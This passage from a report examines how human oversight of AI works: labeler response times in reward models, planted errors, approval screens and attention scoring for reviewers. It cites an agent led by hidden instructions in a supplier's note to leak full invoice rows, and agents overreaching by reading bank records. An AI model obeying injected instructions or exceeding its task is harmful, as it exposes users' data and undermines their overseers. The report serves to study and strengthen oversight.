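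The reward model learns to reproduce these rankings as well as the choices. Suppose a labeler chose quickly on one pair and slowly on another. The method treats this as a ranking of three items: the fast choice, the slow choice, and a fixed marker with strength zero. The chance that an item with strength s comes first is exp(s) divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the items, and the same rule then applies to those that remain. If the reward model gives the fast choice a strength of 2 and the slow one a strength of 1, the observed ranking has a probability of

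e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) = 0.49.

If the strengths were swapped, the probability would be 0.22. Training therefore pushes the reward model toward a larger difference for the faster choice. The marker keeps both strengths positive, so the reward model also learns which answer won. With only one choice in a group, the method is identical to the Bradley–Terry model.

The method did well with simulated times. On small artificial datasets in which some groups of labelers were much faster than others, it needed only 61 to 83 percent as much data to match the accuracy of training on choices alone. When a drift-diffusion model generated the data, the method predicted new choices with 77.7 percent accuracy, compared with 76.3 percent for choices alone. When the researchers shuffled the times so that they carried no information, accuracy fell to 67.2 percent, much worse than using no times at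 all.

They then used MultiPref, a dataset of AI answer comparisons by 227 people that includes how long each annotation took. They trained reward models on one annotation per pair of answers and tested them on RewardBench 2, which measures how well reward models recognise better answers.

| What determined the ranking | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (choices alone) | 52.6 |
| Recorded annotation time | 47.2 |
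| Random order | 47.7 |
| Labelers' own statement that a preference was slight or clear | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four labelers | 55.6 |

Recorded times were no more useful than random numbers, and using them lowered the score by more than five points. On new comparisons from MultiPref itself, recorded times and random rankings again did about equally well (72.4 and 72.2 percent). Both beat choices alone (70.9 percent), but choices alone reached 74.2 percent when the researchers stopped training earlier.

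Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the dataset's procedure may explain the failure. The recorded time covered the whole annotation, including questions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and a written justification. Someone with a strong preference might spend longer writing a justification and so appear to have a weak preference. Grouping by labeler and text length could not correct for that. A simpler task that timed only the choice might give better results. But across the three methods, this failed test is the only one that used recorded times from people comparing AI answers.

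Agreement between labelers worked best, but it requires several people to judge each pair, while a timestamp takes no extra work to collect. The labelers' own statements take less work than agreement, but their gain of 0.6 points over choices alone could be due to chance.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

All three methods assume there is a preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often false. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again later. Some had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Other people make up an opinion on the spot, much as in Koriat and Adiv's model, so a different wording can produce a different answer.

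Someone who has no preference but still tries to choose will usually be slow, so the time-based methods would correctly give that choice little weight. But someone with no preference may also pick an answer immediately to get past the question, and these methods would then treat that answer as a strong preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and some scored the same reply to the same message more than once. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to having no opinion, 14 to an opinion made up on the spot, 4 to misreading or confusion about the task, and 1 to a real but unsettled view.

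These labels depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. The researchers classified all 18 cases that involved greetings and similar pleasantries as having no opinion, reasoning that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about such exchanges. But a person who moved the slider carelessly would leave the same record as someone with no opinion. The researchers also looked only at inconsistent scores, so the 25 cases do not show how common it is to have no opinion.

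In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. The set included three pairs in which both requests meant the same thing but were worded differently. A person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale 16.7 percent of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

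Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. If this is right, inconsistent raters make the combined ratings more lenient as well as noisier.

However, they measured inconsistency here by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of requests, not by repeating questions. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones would vary a lot within the theme and could count as inconsistent, while someone who rated nearly everything about privacy as very harmful would look consistent. This might explain part of the 13-point difference.

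Filtering raters can also change a verdict without improving it. The researchers simulated panels of five people and compared them with panels drawn from everyone. Using only consistent people changed the majority verdict on 17 requests, and using only inconsistent people changed it on 11. Some requests were probably so close that almost any change in the panel could change the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. Like the filters that remove dissenters, this one could simply remove the more lenient raters.

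### Asking again and swapping the order

A more direct test is to show a labeler the same pair twice, with enough other work in between that they are unlikely to remember it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 50 cents a rating, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

The second showing can also swap the order of the two answers. This table shows how often different labelers would choose the same answer both times under the drift-diffusion model with a = 1, if they don't remember the pair.

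| Labeler | Same order | Order swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Has a fairly clear preference (v = 1) | 79% | 79% |
| Is nearly indifferent (v = 0.25) | 53% | 53% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks the first answer | 100% | 0% |

A labeler who always clicks the first answer looks perfectly reliable when a comparison is repeated in the same order, but swapping the answers reveals the habit. A developer can also detect the habit across a group without repeating comparisons, as long as the order is random. If 20 percent of labelers always click the first answer and the rest choose it half the time, the group will choose it in 60 percent of comparisons instead of the expected 50 percent.

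Twenty repeated pairs per person are enough for a rough check. If labelers have to match their earlier choices on at least 14 of them, about 6 percent of random clickers will pass and about 11 percent of people with fairly clear preferences will fail. The test is less reliable if the two options are close in many of the repeated pairs, since careful people will often contradict themselves on those.

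Passing both tests doesn't prove that a choice is based on the content the developer cares about. A labeler who always picks the longer answer would pass without reading either one. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people may also differ consistently in what they mean by "helpful", with one person looking for information and another for emotional support. Repeating the question cannot reveal that difference.

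### Inconsistency can be honest

The table also shows the main objection to filtering people by consistency. Someone who is nearly indifferent repeats a choice 53 percent of the time, barely more than someone who clicks at random. But the nearly indifferent person has read both answers and found them about equally good, which is worth knowing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this point. They consider choosing A over B in 75 percent of contexts a weak preference, and think training on it can be defensible.

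Response times may help distinguish uncertain labelers from careless ones. In the model, the nearly indifferent labeler takes 0.98 time units on average, while the careless ones in the earlier examples took 0.1. Inconsistent choices are therefore more likely to reflect honest uncertainty when they are slow and carelessness when they are fast, although careless people can also be slow.

Discarding inconsistent choices also makes the remaining preferences look too strong. Suppose a person chooses A over B 75 percent of the time, and a developer asks twice and keeps the pair only if both choices match. The person chooses A twice 56.25 percent of the time and B twice 6.25 percent of the time, so A wins 90 percent of the pairs that remain. In the Bradley–Terry model, this doubles the estimated strength of the preference, whatever the original percentage was. If the developer filters only some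 of the data this way, the reward model will learn exaggerated differences only for those data.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting labelers who can't decide answer "unsure" without penalty. Developers would then have to keep those answers. About 26 percent of the MultiPref annotations were ties, and Kaufmann and colleagues discarded them before training, although they note that ties could be evidence of a small difference.

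## What should an oversight pipeline measure, and how should it treat a suspiciously fast judgment?

Oversight pipelines use human verdicts as training labels and approvals, and two methods of scalable oversight, debate and critique, also depend on them. In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question too hard for a human judge to settle alone, and the judge decides which made the better case. In critique, an AI model lists possible faults in a piece of work, and a human reviewer decides which ones are real. In both methods, a short verdict covers work that might take days to check in full. A judge can easily reach one without reading much by picking the debater who sounds more confident, and a reviewer can do so by accepting every listed fault. If developers train the debaters on verdicts given this way, they will reward whatever persuades a judge who skims.

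### How one careless verdict spreads

Careless labels affect a chatbot's answers even on subjects that no careless labeler saw. Suppose labelers who read the answers have no preference between long and short ones, but 10 percent of labelers don't read and pick whichever looks longer. The longer answer then wins 55 percent of comparisons (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1), and a Bradley–Terry reward model learns to give it a bonus of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Training then pushes the chatbot toward longer answers on every subject.

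A careless approval also covers later actions when the software turns it into a standing permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how options such as Claude Code's "always allow" replace many decisions with one. If an agent runs scripts 40 times a day, one click on "always allow" covers 2,400 runs over 60 working days.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports about what agents had done to people's files. In 80 of the 105, the actions were auto-approved, in some cases because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. These reports cannot show how often auto-approval causes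 harm, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Other decisions don't dilute a standing permission the way other labels can dilute a careless label, which a developer can also remove before training. So it is reasonable to ask more of a reviewer who clicks "always allow" than of one who clicks "allow once". For instance, the software could list what the permission would have covered in the past week and make it expire after a month.

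### What to record

A log of verdicts and response times is not enough to interpret a fast verdict. A pipeline needs to record at least five things.

Active viewing time counts only the seconds when the reviewer had the case in front of them. The length and difficulty of the case indicate how much time it needed. Estimates of difficulty are better when they come from reviewers who caught planted errors in similar cases, because the average reviewer may not be reading. A list of the evidence the reviewer opened shows what they could have based the verdict on. Repeat consistency shows whether the reviewer gives the same verdict when the case comes back, and planted errors show whether they judge faulty cases differently from good ones.

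*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar list for banks. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

| What the pipeline needs to know | Minimal record | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How long the reviewer looked | Active viewing time | Time to approval |
| How much there was to take in | Length and difficulty | – |
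| What the verdict could rest on | Evidence opened | Whether the screen showed the affected resource and the consequence |
| Whether the reviewer would say it again | Repeat consistency | – |
| Whether the reviewer catches faults | Planted errors | Planted errors and a sample of reviews checked for quality |
| Whether the reviewer ever objects | – | Edit and rejection rates |

The banking proposal's main gap is that it doesn't measure how difficult each case is. Without that, a bank cannot distinguish a quick approval of a familiar request from a quick approval of a hard one. Edit and rejection rates are easy to collect but, like approval rates, cannot separate trust from inattention. The sampled quality checks usefully add to the minimal record, since planted errors cover only the faults that somebody thought to plant.

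Hsu and colleagues also use evidence of reflexive approval to sort agents into tiers of autonomy. In one tier, a person approves every material action. In the next, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. If a bank's logs consistently show reflexive approval, the agent belongs in the more autonomous tier, even if the software still requires a click. This makes careless approval a problem for the institution that claims to have human oversight, as well as for the reviewer. Someone would still have to decide how much reflexive approval should move an agent to the more autonomous tier.

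### Combining the signals

Suppose a reviewer quickly approves an easy request to run a script. Earlier that hour they missed a planted error, but this time they opened the script before approving it. The pipeline can combine these signals by starting with the odds that the reviewer was attentive and multiplying them by a factor for each signal. Each factor is the chance of seeing that signal from an attentive reviewer divided by the chance of seeing it from an inattentive one.

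| Signal | Attentive reviewers | Inattentive reviewers | Factor | Odds of attention | Chance of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Fast answer on an easy case | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 3.1 to 1 | 76% |
| Missed a planted error | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 0.66 to 1 | 40% |
| Opened the evidence | 80% | 20% | 4 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |

The reviewer was therefore probably attentive, despite the speed and the earlier miss. If they had left the script closed, the last factor would have been 0.25 instead of 4, and the chance that they were attentive would have been 14 percent. If they had opened it but the case had been so hard that only 5 percent of attentive reviewers would answer fast, the chance would have been 16 percent.

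The calculation assumes that the signals are independent once we know whether the reviewer was attentive, which is often false. Take a case of middling difficulty, which attentive reviewers answer fast 30 percent of the time, so a fast answer has a factor of 0.33. If a reviewer answers fast and opens nothing, multiplying the prior odds of 4 by 0.33 for speed and 0.25 for opening nothing gives a 25 percent chance that the reviewer was attentive. But if everyone who opens nothing answers fast, speed adds no information, and the correct odds are 4 × 0.25 = 1, or a 50 percent chance.

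The missed planted error also came from a different case, so it counts in full only if the reviewer was in the same state both times. An error they missed last month should count for much less than one they missed ten minutes ago.

### What to do about a doubtful verdict

A doubtful verdict matters more when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose 1 percent of actions are faulty, and attentive reviewers miss 20 percent of the faulty ones while inattentive reviewers miss 95 percent. Suppose also that a second review takes two minutes and catches 80 percent of the faults the first review missed.

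| Chance that the first reviewer was attentive | Faulty actions approved per 1,000 | A second review is worth the time if a fault costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2.2 | 19 hours |
| 72% | 4.1 | 10 hours |
| 16% | 8.3 | 5 hours |

The threshold for a second look falls only by a factor of about four when we go from being nearly certain that the reviewer was paying attention to strongly suspecting that they weren't. The harm from a fault varies far more, from a minute spent rebuilding a folder to the loss of a company's database. The decision to take a second look should therefore usually depend on the stakes, and the reviewer's apparent attention matters mainly for actions near the threshold.

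If a fault would do little harm and be easy to undo, the pipeline can accept an approval that looks careless, but it should not record the work as checked.

Asking the same reviewer again makes sense when the doubt is about one verdict and the action can wait. It takes little time and does not accuse anyone. The repeated case should change something that matters, such as the target of a deletion, because a reviewer who approves everything will also give the same answer to an exact repeat. Asking again does not help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to spot the fault.

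A second reviewer is worth adding when the action is expensive or irreversible, or when the first reviewer has missed planted errors of the same kind.

Lowering a verdict's weight works only for training labels, since an action such as a deletion either happens or doesn't. A developer could give this reviewer's label a weight of 0.72, so that it still influences the reward model, but less. The weight should depend on the signs of attention and not on whether the labeler agreed with the majority, because weighting by agreement would suppress dissent just as agreement-based filters do.

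Cutting a reviewer's load is the right response to a pattern, such as a catch rate that falls late in every shift or across a whole team. It may also help when reviewers deliberately skip checks because most requests are trivial. If the software handles the trivial requests, a larger share of the rest will be worth checking.

### Why a second signature may add little

If two attentive reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults independently, together they miss 4 percent. If two inattentive reviewers each miss 95 percent, together they still miss about 90 percent, so the second catches only another 5 percent of faults. Testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, so two such testers working independently would let about 75 percent through.

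Reviewers' lapses may also coincide, because people on the same team often have the same quotas and tiring hours. Suppose each reviewer is attentive 80 percent of the time. One reviewer then misses 35 percent of faults. A pair misses 12 percent if their lapses are unrelated, but 21 percent if they are always attentive or inattentive together.

Having two reviewers can also give each one less reason to check. In Lijo's model, checking stops being worthwhile once errors are rare enough, and a second reviewer may assume the first has already removed most of them. Drawing the second reviewer from a different shift or team and hiding the first verdict can reduce these problems. The pipeline should also send the second reviewer planted errors that appear to have passed the first review, to measure what the second check adds.

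### Showing what an action would do

Reviewers also approve bad actions because the screen doesn't show what is wrong with them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so even a careful reviewer who sees only this request has little reason to block it.

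Each of 80 volunteers used only one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were malicious. The conventional screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement of the consequence, for instance that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The statement did not say whether this broke the user's rules.

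| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 0.210 |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 0.187 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 0.164 |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 0.143 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from the consequence statement is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range is from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

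People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence statement than with the full log, and did at least as well. A manager who judged the two screens by viewing time would probably have wrongly chosen the full log.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between people's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who is 90 percent sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Scores were better with the consequence statement than with the short description, but mainly because people made fewer mistakes. With the short description, 68.3 percent of decisions were correct, and a person who always stated 68.3 percent confidence would have scored 0.217. The actual score was 0.210. With the consequence statement, always stating the average accuracy would have scored 0.155, and the actual score was 0.143. Confidence therefore did little to separate right decisions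 from wrong ones on either screen.

The better screens also had drawbacks. Suppose a company handles 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, and the rates from the experiment apply. Replacing the short description with the consequence statement would stop about three more unsafe actions, but it would also block about 58 more legitimate ones and add nearly five hours of reviewing. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the three unsafe actions would do. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request would probably also catch a smaller share than these volunteers, who saw malicious requests half the time.

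### Fewer decisions

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts, which might mean that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested an extreme version of this idea, in which people wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do. The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's goals, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget.

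According to Salerno and colleagues, the rules blocked less of this overreach than having people approve each action or having an AI model decide. People also explicitly approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. One likely difficulty is that people who write rules in advance can't foresee every request, and a useful-sounding action can fit a general rule even though nobody wanted it.

A less extreme option is to ask people to check at a few points during a task. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred this to checking only at the end, but that preference doesn't show that people catch more errors this way.

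Software can also decide the clear cases and leave the unclear ones to people. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where an agent's files came from and compares each action with the user's instructions. They tested it on 240 actions, half of them violations. It raised 107 correct alerts and 5 false ones, and marked another 8 actions as undecided for lack of evidence. If people reviewed only those 8, their load would fall by 97 percent. Six of the 8 were violations, so reviewers would not get used to seeing nothing wrong. However, no person would see the 7 violations the monitor missed.

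### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

When an AI model lists possible faults before a person has looked, the person's verdict may simply follow the list. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, tested this by asking reviewers to mark the scenes in AI-generated product advertisements where the product looked wrong. With the AI's findings on screen, the majority marked 58 percent of scenes. When two reviewers later saw the same 60 ads without the findings, they marked 26 percent on average.

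One of those two had reviewed the ads both with and without the findings on screen, two weeks apart. Without the findings, this reviewer marked 25 percent of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21 percent in the next 20 and 12 percent in the last 20. The median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.9 and then 1.5. With the findings, the same reviewer had marked 61, 50 and 59 percent of scenes in the same three groups, so there is no sign that the later ads had fewer faults. The decline without the findings looks like fading attention, though the evidence comes from one person and an exploratory analysis.

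Taking longer did not close the gap either. The median review with the findings lasted 4.1 minutes, and reviews without them that lasted at least that long still marked only 35 percent of scenes.

Nobody established which defects these ads really had, so we can't tell which marks were right. The AI may have pointed out real defects that people overlook, or persuaded them to accept false ones. Reviewers accepted 75 percent of its product findings in the main round, but only 46 percent of its flags were correct on a separate set of scenes that people had labeled without seeing its output. The two figures are hard to compare because the ads in the main round probably contained more defects.

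The AI's findings also made reviewers more likely to agree. Among problems in scenes that several people had seen, 90 percent of those the AI had not flagged were marked by only one person, compared with 12 percent of those it had flagged. Two reviewers who read the AI's critique are therefore not independent checks, even if both are attentive.

A pipeline could get some of the benefits of both methods by asking reviewers for a verdict, then showing them the AI's findings and letting them revise it. Keeping both verdicts would show how often the findings changed a reviewer's mind. Planting a few false findings would show whether reviewers check the findings or just accept them. This would take longer than collecting one verdict, so it makes most sense for a sample of cases and for high-stakes cases.

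### Would reviewers just learn to wait?

Reviewers who know that someone is timing them can leave a request open for a few extra seconds. Survey respondents who got messages asking them to slow down likewise took longer without clearly becoming more accurate.

Gaming can even reverse what a fast answer indicates. In the combined update, a fast answer on an easy case counted slightly against the reviewer because 90 percent of inattentive reviewers answered fast, compared with 70 percent of attentive ones. If inattentive reviewers learned to wait and answered fast only 50 percent of the time, the factor for a fast answer would rise from 0.78 to 1.4, and it would count in the reviewer's favor. Opening evidence is just as easy to fake. If 70 percent of inattentive reviewers opened it instead of 20 percent, the factor for opening evidence would fall from 4 to 1.14. With the other factors unchanged,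 the estimated chance of attention would fall from 72 to 43 percent.

A pipeline can limit gaming by setting no minimum time and paying no bonuses for slower work. It should also keep re-estimating the factors from planted errors, which are harder to game if the pipeline also plants good cases and regularly replaces old planted cases.

### The cost to reviewers

Detailed monitoring can make a tedious job worse. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, warn that long periods of overseeing AI can be monotonous and stressful. They gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was not about surveillance, but it would have been unfair to time these people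 and warn them about haste when someone else had set the time limit.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the more general danger that poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The best response is to use the record first to change the work, by cutting quotas, improving screens and removing pointless requests. An employer should also tell reviewers what it records and that it plants errors. It should not discipline anyone over a few fast answers or one missed planted error, because the evidence is too weak.

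The record could also penalise experts who recognise cases quickly. On a hard case, a fast answer multiplies the odds that the reviewer was paying attention by 0.056. Catching a planted error multiplies those odds by 16, because attentive reviewers catch 80 percent of planted errors and inattentive ones catch 5 percent. The product is 0.89, so one caught error almost cancels the suspicion from one fast answer. This protects experts only if the pipeline has recently tested them with planted errors of the kind they specialise in. A new reviewer who is naturally quick has no such record, and would at first face more repeated questions and second reviews than a slower colleague.

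### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The law treats AI as high-risk in certain uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, so Article 14 usually doesn't apply to a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an AI produces.

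These duties concern what overseers are able to do, and Article 14 sets no minimum reviewing time or required rate of catching errors. A reviewer could have every ability on the list and still approve everything without reading it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses empirical tests of whether oversight works. Such tests could use planted errors.

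The article comes closest to requiring independent checks in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control where this requirement would be disproportionate.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. This last duty could apply to the oversight pipeline itself, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes some AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

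None of these high-risk rules apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted in 2026, postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.
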